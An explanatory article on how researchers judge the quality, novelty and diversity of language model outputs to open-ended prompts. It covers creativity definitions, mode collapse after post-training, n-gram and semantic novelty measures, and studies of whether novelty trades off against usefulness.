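# Judging quality and novelty together in open-ended model outputs

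## What it means for an output to be good, new or varied

An open-ended prompt is a request to a language model that has many acceptable answers, such as a request for a joke about coffee, a short story or a research idea. Language models are programs that generate text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluating their answers to open-ended prompts is harder than marking a maths test, partly because there is no answer key and partly because a popular model will answer the same request many thousands of times. An evaluator has to judge whether each answer is good and whether the answers are new and different from one another.

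Suppose two models each answer the coffee prompt ten times. Model A tells the same joke every time: the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Model B tells ten different jokes. A couple are very good, most are passable and a few are bad. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of Model A's repetition, in which a model answers five identical requests with this same joke.

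Suppose a judge scores the jokes out of 10. The mugging joke gets an 8, so Model A averages 8. Model B's jokes get 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, an average of 5.6. Model A is the better choice for someone who wants one joke, but someone who will read all ten and keep the best is better off with Model B, because its best joke scores higher than any of Model A's.

Quality is how well one output serves its purpose. A judge can assess a joke's quality from the joke alone. Novelty is how far one output departs from a reference set, meaning a stated body of earlier work or responses, so the judge also needs a list of existing jokes. Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another, so the judge needs at least two jokes from the same model but no outside list.

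Researchers do not always distinguish between these terms. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity in the sense just given, despite its name, by counting how many meaningfully different answers a model gives when asked the same thing repeatedly.

### The standard definition of creativity

The pairing of "good" with "new" comes from psychology. In 2012, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out what psychologists now call the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness. In *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Colin (2017) lists near-synonyms that other researchers have used for each, including novelty and uniqueness for originality, and usefulness, value, fit and appropriateness for effectiveness. Colin also points out that originality is relative to some group or history, and effectiveness to some goal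 or set of values. A claim that an output is creative is therefore incomplete until someone states what each is relative to.

The idea is much older than 2012. On a common but disputed reading, Immanuel Kant required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original, because "there can be original nonsense" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Creativity*, 2023). Runco and Jaeger credited the first clear version to the psychologist Morris Stein, who in 1953 described a creative work as a novel one "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group" at some point in time (quoted in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*). Sarkar and Chakrabarti later reviewed more than 200 definitions, and the factors they found fell into the same two groups, according to *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems*.

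Creativity requires both novelty and usefulness because neither is enough alone. A long random string of letters is almost certainly new, but nobody would praise it. Language models produce subtler cases. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) quote a generated phrase, "stitched the frayed edges of cloaks and ragged seams of fear", whose word sequence is unusual but makes little sense. Usefulness without novelty also falls short. A forger who can reproduce the *Mona Lisa* has skill, and the copy may please everyone who sees it, but it is not original. Similarly, the mugging joke works, but retelling it is not a creative act.

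Some philosophers deny that a creative thing must be valuable. Their counterexamples are usually immoral, such as an ingenious new method of torture. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, and a torture device can be good as a torture device. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird disagree. They imagine an elaborate device that kills its victims too quickly to cause the intended suffering. It is useless even to its maker, but they hold that it may still be creative. Evaluators of model outputs mostly don't need to settle this argument, because scoring quality and novelty separately leaves open whether a new but useless thing is creative. Quality as defined above is also close to Gaut's "good of its kind".

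Others add conditions on how creative work is made, for instance that an agent must have made it. On that view, a language model's joke might not be creative, however fresh and funny it is. Quality and novelty scores do not settle whether it is creative, because they describe the joke rather than how it was made.

A gap that matters more here is that the standard definition applies to single products, not sets. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Runco and Jaeger for the claim that creative ideas must be novel, diverse and valuable, but the two-part definition does not include diversity. Adding it is sensible because a model that answers the same prompt for many people has, in effect, a distribution of answers, and we should examine its shape.

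### Quality, novelty and diversity as averages

Chen and colleagues write each property as an expectation: an average over everything the model might output, with each output weighted by its probability. Let $x$ be a prompt drawn from some collection $\mathcal{Q}$, and let $y$ be a response that the model $M$ gives to it. Let $\mu_x(y)$ be the utility of that response, a number for how useful it is. Let $d$ be a measure of how dissimilar two responses are, and let $\mathcal{R}_x$ be the reference set for the prompt. Then:

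$$J_{\text{quality}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{Q},\; y \sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\mu_x(y)\right]$$

$$J_{\text{novelty}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{Q},\; y \sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_x} d(y, r)\right]$$

$$J_{\text{diversity}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{Q},\; y, y' \sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\left[d(y, y')\right]$$

Quality is the expected utility of a response. Novelty is the expected distance from a response to the *nearest* item in the reference set, because a joke copied from the set should count as old even if it is far from every other joke there. Chen and colleagues fill the reference set with responses from a baseline model, but the formula works with any set the evaluator can justify. Diversity is the expected distance between two responses, $y$ and $y'$, that the model gives independently to the same prompt.

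A small invented example shows how the quantities differ. Let $d$ be 0 when two outputs tell the same joke and 1 when they tell different ones. Let the reference set be twenty well-known coffee jokes, including the mugging joke. The average of $d$ over the 45 pairs among ten outputs estimates diversity.

| Ten outputs | Quality (0–10) | Novelty (0–1) | Diversity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-known joke, ten times (Model A) | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
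| Ten different jokes of uneven quality, four of them on the list (Model B) | 5.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ten different jokes, all on the list | 7.0 | 0 | 1 |
| One fresh, funny joke, ten times | 8.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten different strings of unrelated coffee words | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Model A's outputs are high on quality but low on novelty and variety. The ten jokes copied from the list are as varied as possible, but none is new. The strings of coffee words are new and varied but worthless. The row with one new joke told ten times is the most likely to mislead an evaluator, because each copy is good and new when judged alone, yet a user who asks for another joke will get the same one.

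### How a base model becomes an assistant

Chat assistants start out as base models, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Given the coffee prompt, a base model continues it the way such text tends to continue, perhaps with a joke, another request for a joke, or an opinion about decaf. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant in several stages, known together as post-training.

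Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People, or another model, write example answers to many prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. The model learns by imitation to answer a request instead of continuing it.

In preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers commonly use the resulting pairs in two ways.

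One way is to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score $r(x, y)$, and then to apply reinforcement learning. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap in reward, through the function $1/(1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means the rater picks $y_1$ about 88% of the time. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the form that Zhang, Yu and colleagues use, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

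$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, typically the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

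The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the same objective but skips the separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the baseline. Developers can also combine methods. The models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For maths and code, that last stage often replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, but no such program exists for jokes.

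The reward term gives the model no incentive to vary its outputs. If ten jokes each get a reward of 8, the model averages 8 whether it repeats one of them or rotates through all ten. If one joke gets 8.1 instead, the reward term is highest when the model tells only that joke. The KL penalty counteracts this, but only by pulling the model back towards whatever variety $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ had.

The objective does not necessarily make a model repeat itself. Among answers with exactly equal rewards, the optimum of the full objective keeps the proportions they had in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so some other factor must favor certain answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point to typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar or predictable text over equally good but less usual text, which gives the familiar joke a slightly higher reward. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating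 Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point to the training process. They study reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where every correct answer earns the same reward. An answer with a small early lead appears more often in the model's own samples, so training reinforces it more often, and the lead grows.

### Mode collapse, and why one answer per prompt cannot reveal it

The mode of a distribution is its most common value. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers even though many would be acceptable. Researchers first used the term for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model best known for producing images. These networks could become more repetitive the longer they trained. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) is an early paper that applies the term to language models.

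The last clause of the definition matters because it excludes questions with only one right answer. A model that gives the same date every time someone asks for Albert Einstein's birthday has not collapsed, because that date is correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) includes the same condition in its own definition, under which a few responses dominate even though many others would earn comparable rewards. Sampling settings also matter, since software that always picks the most probable next token will normally return the same joke on every run, even if the model could have told many others. Several groups have measured a loss of variety after preference tuning, but the definition does not depend on the cause.

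Most tests of language models can't detect any of this. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single or best answer to each prompt.

Such a test draws one answer per prompt, scores it and averages the scores to estimate $J_{\text{quality}}$. On the coffee prompt, Model B's expected score would be 5.6, the same as for a model that always told one joke worth 5.6. If Model B dropped nine of its jokes and kept only the one that earned a 9, its expected score would rise from 5.6 to 9, so it would do better on the test even though its diversity would fall to zero.

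Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, prove a version of this for generative perplexity, a popular measure of generated text. It scores a text by how improbable it is under a second, frozen language model, and lower is better. A generator's average score can't be lower than the score of its best text, so the best possible result goes to a generator that always produces the single text most probable under the scoring model. A generator that perfectly reproduced the scoring model's own range of text would score worse.

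To tell Model A from Model B, an evaluator has to give each the same prompt at least twice and compare the answers. Examining each answer more closely does not help because, as Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness*, collapsed outputs are high-quality on the dimensions that per-output metrics measure, so no single output has a defect to find. Adding a novelty score catches Model A, whose joke is on the list, but not a model that repeats one fresh joke. Using more prompts does not help either, because jokes about coffee, tea and rain differ in topic anyway. A practitioner interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B", which is literally true of the coffee jokes if the mugging joke is one of Model B's ten.

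## Deciding what counts as good and what it must be new against

Before anyone rates the coffee jokes, the evaluator has to decide whether to ask the judges for one creativity score or several, what "good" means for the task, and what an answer must differ from to count as new. These decisions can change the findings. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 papers and found conflicting results. Studies that compare outputs with web text report that novelty improves as models get larger, while studies that compare responses with one another report that diversity falls.

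### One score or several

A questionnaire with the single question "How creative is this?" leaves judges to decide what to reward. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) lists standards that people can apply, including joy, artistry, social harmony, advanced technology and brand name as well as novelty and usefulness. Two judges may both give a joke 5 out of 10, one because it is funny but old and the other because it is new but isn't funny.

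*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) used separate questions to distinguish novelty from quality. Evaluators rated metaphors from 0 to 100 on novelty, surprise, appropriateness and how well the writer's explanation captured why the metaphor worked. The novelty and surprise ratings agreed closely enough (a reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect) for the researchers to average them into one score. The other two ratings also agreed closely (0.87), so the researchers averaged them into a second score. They also asked evaluators to give roughly as many ratings below 50 as above. This spreads the scores out but makes them relative to the batch, so you can't tell from an average near 50 whether the metaphors were good.

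Judges also have to assess quality and novelty separately. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, used language models to judge machine-written research ideas. They told the quality judge to ignore novelty when scoring an idea's significance. In one of their two novelty tests, they told the judge to ignore feasibility, importance and writing quality. For *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), a language model first rewrote every idea in about 100 words of plain prose, so that style would not sway the five human judges. This is sensible for ideas but not for jokes, because a joke's quality depends on its wording.

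Separate scores are safer because an evaluator can combine them afterwards, as that last study did by multiplying novelty by usefulness, but can't recover them from a single overall score. An overall question is still worth adding to learn what the judges themselves mean by "creative".

### What "good" means for the task

Before anyone can judge quality, the evaluator has to state what the output is for. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, chose different criteria for each of three tasks:

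| Task | Quality criteria |
|---|---|
| Solve a practical problem with everyday objects | Feasibility, safety, effectiveness |
| Propose a research idea | Feasibility, scientific accuracy, relevance |
| Write a story that joins a given opening and ending | Coherence, realism, plot completion |

Some of these criteria are debatable. Realism suits certain stories, but a good ghost story could lose marks for lacking it. Saakyan and colleagues instead asked whether each phrase made sense in its context, and their definition allowed deliberate oddity, as in surreal writing.

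How the criteria combine matters too. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues scored research ideas from 1 to 10 on validity, feasibility, significance and clarity, then averaged the scores. An idea with scores of 3, 6, 6 and 9 therefore gets the same 6 as an idea with a 6 on everything, even though a 3 on validity means the approach probably can't support its central claim. If a serious flaw makes an answer useless, the evaluator should set a minimum score for that criterion so that clear writing can't make up for it.

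### New against the training data

*CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short Persian literary texts, draws on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden to distinguish novelty relative to everything a culture has produced from novelty relative to one maker's earlier work. Everything a culture has produced would be the ideal reference set, but nobody can search all of it. Evaluators commonly use the model's training data, other responses to the same prompt, the published literature or the judge's own experience instead.

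Training data is the natural choice for finding out whether a model is copying. Researchers usually search it with n-gram novelty, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a corpus (a large body of text) and a length *n*.
2. List every run of *n* words in the output.
3. Look up each run in the corpus.
4. Divide the number of missing runs by the total number of runs.

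When *n* is 4, the phrase "the coffee filed a police report" has three four-word runs: "the coffee filed a", "coffee filed a police" and "filed a police report". If the corpus contains only the last one, the novelty is 2/3.

A popular variant, L-uniqueness, counts words instead of runs. A word counts as unoriginal if it lies inside any matching run of at least *L* words. With *L* = 4, the match on "filed a police report" covers four of the six words, so the L-uniqueness is 2/6, or about 0.33, which is half the score from counting runs with the same phrase and corpus. The Creativity Index, a widely used measure, adds up L-uniqueness over a range of lengths, from 5 to 12 in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026). *CreativityPrism* (2025) divides the total by eight to give a score between 0 and 1.

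Such scores depend heavily on the corpus. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, scored the same plot summaries against two corpora, using five-word runs. Human-written plots scored 0.65 against the first corpus and 0.48 against the second, while model-written plots scored 0.47 and 0.26. The human plots scored higher on both, but their score against the second corpus was about the same as the model plots' score against the first. The scores also depend on the range of run lengths. When Lu and colleagues averaged over lengths from 5 to 11, the gap between human and model plots on the first corpus shrank from 0.18 to 0.05, because most long runs are missing from any corpus and all the scores rise towards 1.

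A deeper problem is that unusual wording is not the same as a new idea. Lu and colleagues also compared unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and both groups scored 0.69 on the first corpus with five-word runs.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, search the training data by meaning instead. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. As in the formula from Chen and colleagues, novelty is the distance to the nearest item in the reference set, here the training data. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and the cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In practice, they retrieve the 100 closest passages and compare them with the output piece by piece. They then divide the similarity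 scores by the typical score for human text from outside the corpus, so a result of 1 means the output is as similar to the training data as that human text typically is.

This method can catch a paraphrase that n-grams miss, but it still scores nonsense as novel, so for some of their tests Davydov and colleagues kept only outputs that passed a check for correctness. It also requires access to the training corpus, which many developers don't publish. And because a training corpus contains far more than any reader has seen, a joke that appeared once on an obscure forum counts as old even if it is new to everyone who hears it.

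### New against other responses to the same prompt

An evaluator can also compare each answer with a pool of other answers to the same request. Chen and colleagues base both their novelty and diversity scores on L-uniqueness, using a different pool for each.

The evaluator has to choose that pool carefully. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) compares models two at a time and builds the pool from the answers of every model except those two. Otherwise, a model's own habits would help define the clichés it has to avoid.

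*GENIE* (2026) describes a more detailed measure of the same name, which scores novelty feature by feature against a population that the evaluator specifies. In the story-writing version, a language model first proposes features of creative writing, and a clustering step groups the proposals. The researchers settled on six: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. For each prompt, a model then writes questions, about 17 on average, and assigns each one to a feature. Another model answers the questions for every story and rates how similar the answers are. The novelty of a story $t$ on a feature $f$ is

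$$G(t,f) = \frac{1}{|Q_f|}\sum_{q \in Q_f}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathrm{dissim}\left(a_q(t),\, a_q(p)\right)$$

where $Q_f$ is the set of questions for that feature, $P$ is the population of stories, and $a_q(t)$ is the answer that story $t$ gives to question $q$.

GENIE averages a story's differences from the whole population, so it measures how unusual an answer is. Suppose the only question about setting is "Where does the story take place?" and the population has four stories, three in a lighthouse and one on a ship. A new story in a lunar market differs from all four and scores 1. A new story in a lighthouse differs from one and scores 0.25. A new story on a ship differs from three and scores 0.75, even though the population already has a ship story. A formula based on the nearest item would give it 0. An evaluator who worries about copying should use the nearest item, and one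 who worries about everyone getting the same story may prefer the average.

To test GENIE, the researchers changed one feature at a time in 100 model-written stories, and separately paraphrased the stories without changing their content. GENIE scores shifted by an average of 0.38 to 1.01 standard deviations for the feature changes, but only 0.03 for the paraphrases. The Creativity Index shifted by 1.29 for paraphrases, more than for a new plot (0.93), so a shift in the index can reflect rewording rather than new content. The test did not fully isolate each feature, because changing the plot or perspective often changed other features too.

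The same experiment supports measuring quality and novelty separately. LitBench, a scoring model trained on people's preferences between stories, gave the edited stories lower scores. The researchers attribute this to forced writing, such as an edit that retold a story in the collective voice of canned goods. Anyone who used LitBench to measure novelty would have concluded that changing a story's plot or setting made it less novel.

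GENIE has so far been tried only on stories, and its results depend on a suitable population. One prompting method, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, seemed to raise novelty the most. But its stories averaged 98 words, against 488 in the population, so the researchers did not accept the comparison. With any pool of responses, a cliché also looks original if it is missing from the pool, as the mugging joke would if none of the other models told it.

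### New against the published literature

For research ideas, the obvious reference set is earlier research. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues use two versions of this set. They gave ten models the titles and abstracts of eight papers at a time, or no papers as a baseline, and collected 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. *Local* novelty compares an idea with the eight papers the model received, while *global* novelty compares it with related work that a judge finds through web search. Both are scored from 1 to 5.

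An idea copied from a ninth paper could score 5 locally and 1 globally. Local novelty measures whether the model went beyond the material it was given, while global novelty estimates whether anyone has had the idea before. Between 2025 and 2026 releases, local novelty rose in three of the four model families in the study, but global novelty did not change significantly in any of them. The researchers scored only 900 ideas for global novelty, compared with 37,500 for local novelty, so the global test could have missed a small improvement.

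A literature search that misses a relevant paper makes an idea look newer than it is. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by capping the judge's stated confidence at 2 out of 5 when the search finds little. They also tell the judge not to rely on blogs, news articles or commercial pages, which keeps the evidence scholarly but could let an idea that a company already sells pass as new. People also find global novelty harder to judge than local novelty. When three PhD students rated 20 ideas, their scores had an average correlation of 0.42 for local novelty and only 0.14 for global novelty.

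### New to the judge: the Saakyan study

Without a list or a search engine, judges compare an output with what they remember. Memory is probably the reference set closest to what an audience experiences, but nobody can inspect it, and it differs between judges. For example, a judge who has never heard the mugging joke would consider it new.

Saakyan and colleagues tested how well n-gram novelty against the training data matches the judgment of 26 professional writers. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. OLMo and OLMo-2, two open models with public training data, each wrote 25 passages from one-sentence summaries of the originals. Three writers read each passage closely. A follow-up added five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

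*AlienBench* (2026) points out that researchers score novelty on different units, including whole outputs, single words and spans of text. Here the unit was a short expression, often a clause. The writers answered three yes-or-no questions about each highlighted one:

- Does it make sense on its own?
- Does it make sense in context?
- Is it novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original given the context of the text?

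An expression counted as creative only if all three answers were yes. Writers could also highlight creative expressions that the researchers had not selected. They gave 8,618 ratings to 2,783 preselected expressions and mostly agreed (kappa was 0.78 for novelty, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

For n-gram novelty, the researchers used a version based on probability. For each word, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training data, then checks how often this word comes next. Perplexity summarizes the results for an expression of $N$ words:

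$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i)\right)^{-1/N}$$

If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.008, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. Rarer continuations push it higher.

Perplexity predicted creativity. Each increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity multiplied the odds of a creative rating by about 1.96, which would raise a 5% chance to about 9%. But about 91% of the ratings for the most unusual quarter of expressions were not creative, and about 79% of the expressions in that quarter did not get a creative rating from any writer.

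Creative expressions are rare, which helps explain the 91% figure. Raters judged preselected expressions novel only 7% of the time, so almost any automatic filter would return mostly uncreative ones. Still, the figure shows that a high n-gram score doesn't prove creativity. The link is even weaker in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), where a perplexity-based score for scientific hypotheses had little or no correlation with people's novelty judgments.

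Perplexity can misjudge creativity in both directions. "Even when you're here, you're not here" has very low perplexity because its word sequences are common, but a writer found it a creative way to show emotional distance. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is highly unusual, but it did not make sense in context.

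Models seem more prone to that second error. Among expressions that made sense on their own, more unusual wording was less likely to make sense in context in both OLMo models, with the odds falling by about 16% per standard deviation for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. There was no such effect in the human passages. The evidence is stronger for OLMo-2, because the difference between OLMo and the human writers could be due to chance. Results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 were in the same direction, but ten passages were too few to be conclusive. For every model tested, the odds of a creative rating were between 50% and 59% of those for human text.

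The novelty question also involved quality. Its instructions gave "a powerful metaphor" and "an insightful literary technique" as examples of what could make an expression novel, and "powerful" and "insightful" are words of praise. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that writers mostly require an expression to make sense before they call it novel, since only 5% of the novel ratings went to expressions that failed in context. But only about 8% of all ratings marked such a failure, so the difference is smaller than the 5% figure alone might suggest.

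### Rating questions for a story task

Suppose the prompt is "Write a 400-word story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter." An evaluator might ask judges to answer these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | What it measures | How a different choice would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does each event make sense given what came before, allowing for deliberate strangeness? | Sense in context | Asking "Is it realistic?" would penalize fantasy. |
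| How well does this work as a story, whether or not you have seen one like it? | Quality | Dropping the second half would let judges reward novelty here too. |
| Here are 20 other stories for this prompt. How different is the plot from the most similar one? | Novelty against other responses | Asking about "most of them" would reward a copy of one unusual story. |
| Compared with fiction you have read, how unusual is the plot? Ignore the quality of the writing. | Novelty against the judge's experience | Asking about "wording" would reward rare phrases attached to a stock plot. |
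| Overall, how creative is the story? | The judge's own mixture of standards | Using this question alone would hide the reason for a low score. |

A story might reveal that the letter is from the keeper's dead wife. If none of the other 20 stories has a ghost, a judge might give the plot a 6 on the third question. The same judge, having read a lot of ghost stories, might give it a 2 on the fourth.

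## Whether novelty costs usefulness

Once an evaluator has separate scores for novelty and quality, the two often turn out to pull against each other. Creativity researchers usually call quality usefulness, and Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, cite three earlier studies in which ideas with higher novelty ratings tended to have lower usefulness ratings. It is tempting to conclude that novelty has a price, but the same negative correlation could arise in at least three ways:

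- New ideas really are worse on average. Most untried premises for a coffee joke fall flat, while the old ones have survived because they work.
- Judges mark down the unfamiliar. The new jokes are just as funny, but they get lower scores.
- The generator makes its output newer by a method that also damages it. A setting that pushes a model towards improbable words makes its jokes both stranger and harder to follow, though a comedian could have written equally new jokes that made sense.

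When more novel outputs are rated less useful, the right response depends on the cause. If novelty itself reduces usefulness, the evaluator has to decide how much quality to give up for it. If the judges are biased, the judging needs to change. If the method used to increase novelty is lowering quality, the developer should try another method.

### Correlations across ideas, judges and models

A correlation describes a trade-off between ideas only if each data point is an idea. Published correlations often use other units.

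Lloyd-Cox and colleagues asked 121 people to rate 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe and 10 real proposals for reviving declining cities. When they averaged each person's ratings of the city proposals, novelty and usefulness had a correlation of 0.49 across people. This means that people who gave higher novelty scores also tended to give higher usefulness scores. It doesn't show whether the more novel proposals were more useful. If one person gave every proposal 6 on both scales and another gave every proposal 3 on both, the correlation across people would be perfect, even though neither person rated any proposal as more novel or useful than another.

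*CreativityPrism* compares 17 language models on eight tasks, so each data point is a model. Its novelty metrics often have weak or negative correlations with its other metrics, and they aren't consistent with one another either. One measures how far the meaning shifts between neighbouring sentences of a story, another measures whether a program differs from known solutions to a coding problem, and the correlation between those two is -0.25. When the researchers average the metrics into one quality score and one novelty score per model, the two rise together, with a correlation of about 0.88 across the 17 published pairs. The likely reason is that stronger models do better at most things, so any one model's most novel outputs could still be its worst.

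Noisy ratings cause a different problem, because they can hide a trade-off that exists. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_N\,\rho_U}$$

where $\rho_N$ and $\rho_U$ are the reliabilities of the novelty and usefulness scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between ideas. With a true correlation of -0.6 and reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.64, an evaluator would see only -0.24.

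When the same judge scores both novelty and usefulness, its errors on the two may be related. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*, Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four small language models score 21,318 descriptions of projects from hackathons, short events where teams build software prototypes. Across projects, the novelty and usefulness scores rose together. The more novel projects may have been more useful, but a judge's good general impression of a project may also have raised both scores. One of the models praised the feasible solution in a description that was almost empty.

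### How judges combine novelty and usefulness

Some evaluators ask only for an overall creativity rating, so it matters how judges arrive at one. For *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?* (2015), Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues collected responses to a verbal task and a drawing task from 1,500 people. Eighteen judges rated the ideas for novelty, usefulness or creativity. Novelty predicted creativity much more strongly than usefulness did. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues report standardized coefficients of 0.75 to 0.81 for novelty and 0.26 to 0.32 for usefulness. A coefficient of 0.75 means that an idea one standard deviation higher in novelty, with the same usefulness, is expected to score 0.75 standard deviations higher in creativity.

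Usefulness predicted creativity only among highly novel ideas, so Diedrich and colleagues call novelty the first-order criterion and usefulness the second-order one. On this account, a judge who has heard a joke many times won't call it creative, however funny it is.

Lloyd-Cox and colleagues tested whether these weights depend on the task. They fitted a separate regression for each person and averaged the coefficients:

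| Ideas | Weight on novelty | Weight on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a table or shoe | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| City proposals | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Judges gave usefulness three times as much weight for the city proposals, which makes sense because a city might carry one out. Novelty still counted for more than usefulness in both cases. The study used only ten proposals, and everyone rated creativity after thinking about novelty and usefulness, so the exact weights may not apply in other settings.

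A second analysis of the everyday objects partly contradicts Diedrich and colleagues. With all scores in standard deviations from the average, the fitted equation was roughly

$$C = 0.04 + 0.49N - 0.10U + 0.08NU$$

for creativity $C$, novelty $N$ and usefulness $U$. The effect of one more unit of usefulness is therefore $-0.10 + 0.08N$. For an idea one standard deviation below average in novelty, this is -0.18, so greater usefulness went with *lower* creativity ratings. For an idea one standard deviation above average, it is -0.02, or practically nothing. Perhaps the most useful of the familiar ideas were also the most obvious.

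These studies describe how people use the word "creative" and don't test whether new ideas work. But they show why an overall creativity score is a poor test of the trade-off between novelty and usefulness. With the average weights in the table, raising a shoe idea's novelty by one standard deviation and lowering its usefulness by the same amount would raise its creativity score by 0.40, so an evaluator looking only at that score would see an improvement.

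### Judges who mark down the unfamiliar

Researchers can test judges for bias by changing their state of mind while keeping the idea the same. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, did this with 140 students. Half wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, which was meant to make them less tolerant of uncertainty. The other half argued that problems have more than one. All the students then rated the creativity of a running shoe that adjusts its fabric thickness to cool the foot and prevent blisters. The first group's average rating was 5.06 out of 7, and the second group's was 5.76. Both groups rated the same shoe, so its quality can't explain the difference.

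The researchers also timed how quickly students paired words such as "novel" with pleasant or unpleasant words. The less tolerant group had more negative associations with creativity relative to practicality, even though the two groups expressed similar attitudes when asked directly. The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment with 73 people, where the uncertainty came from a possible lottery payment. In the shoe experiment, however, these associations accounted for only a small part of the gap in ratings. Adding them to the regression reduced the estimated effect of the essay from 0.64 to 0.56.

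This is good evidence that a judge's state of mind can change a creativity rating. It is weaker evidence that judges underrate the usefulness of new ideas, because the students rated the shoe's creativity, not its usefulness. They also rated no familiar product for comparison, so the essay might have made them rate everything more harshly.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a competition in which a US medical school received 150 research proposals on hormone-related diseases and recruited 142 researchers to evaluate them. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned, anonymized proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on disease care, patients or research.

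To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 11 of them were new, its raw novelty would be 1/6. The researchers converted these shares into percentile ranks.

Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals but declined overall, mainly because of the most novel fifth. A straight-line model is misleading here because it misses the initial rise. In that model, the expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, after allowing for differences in field, the author's publication record and features such as length. The model covered 689 of the 2,130 evaluations.

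Judges' unfamiliarity with a topic does not explain the decline well, because judges whose work was furthest from a proposal's topic gave scores about one point higher than those whose work was closest. Boudreau and colleagues instead suggest that even experts misjudge ideas that depart from a field's usual approach. But they could not randomly assign novelty to the proposals or check their eventual impact, and they acknowledge that the most novel ones may have had worse prospects.

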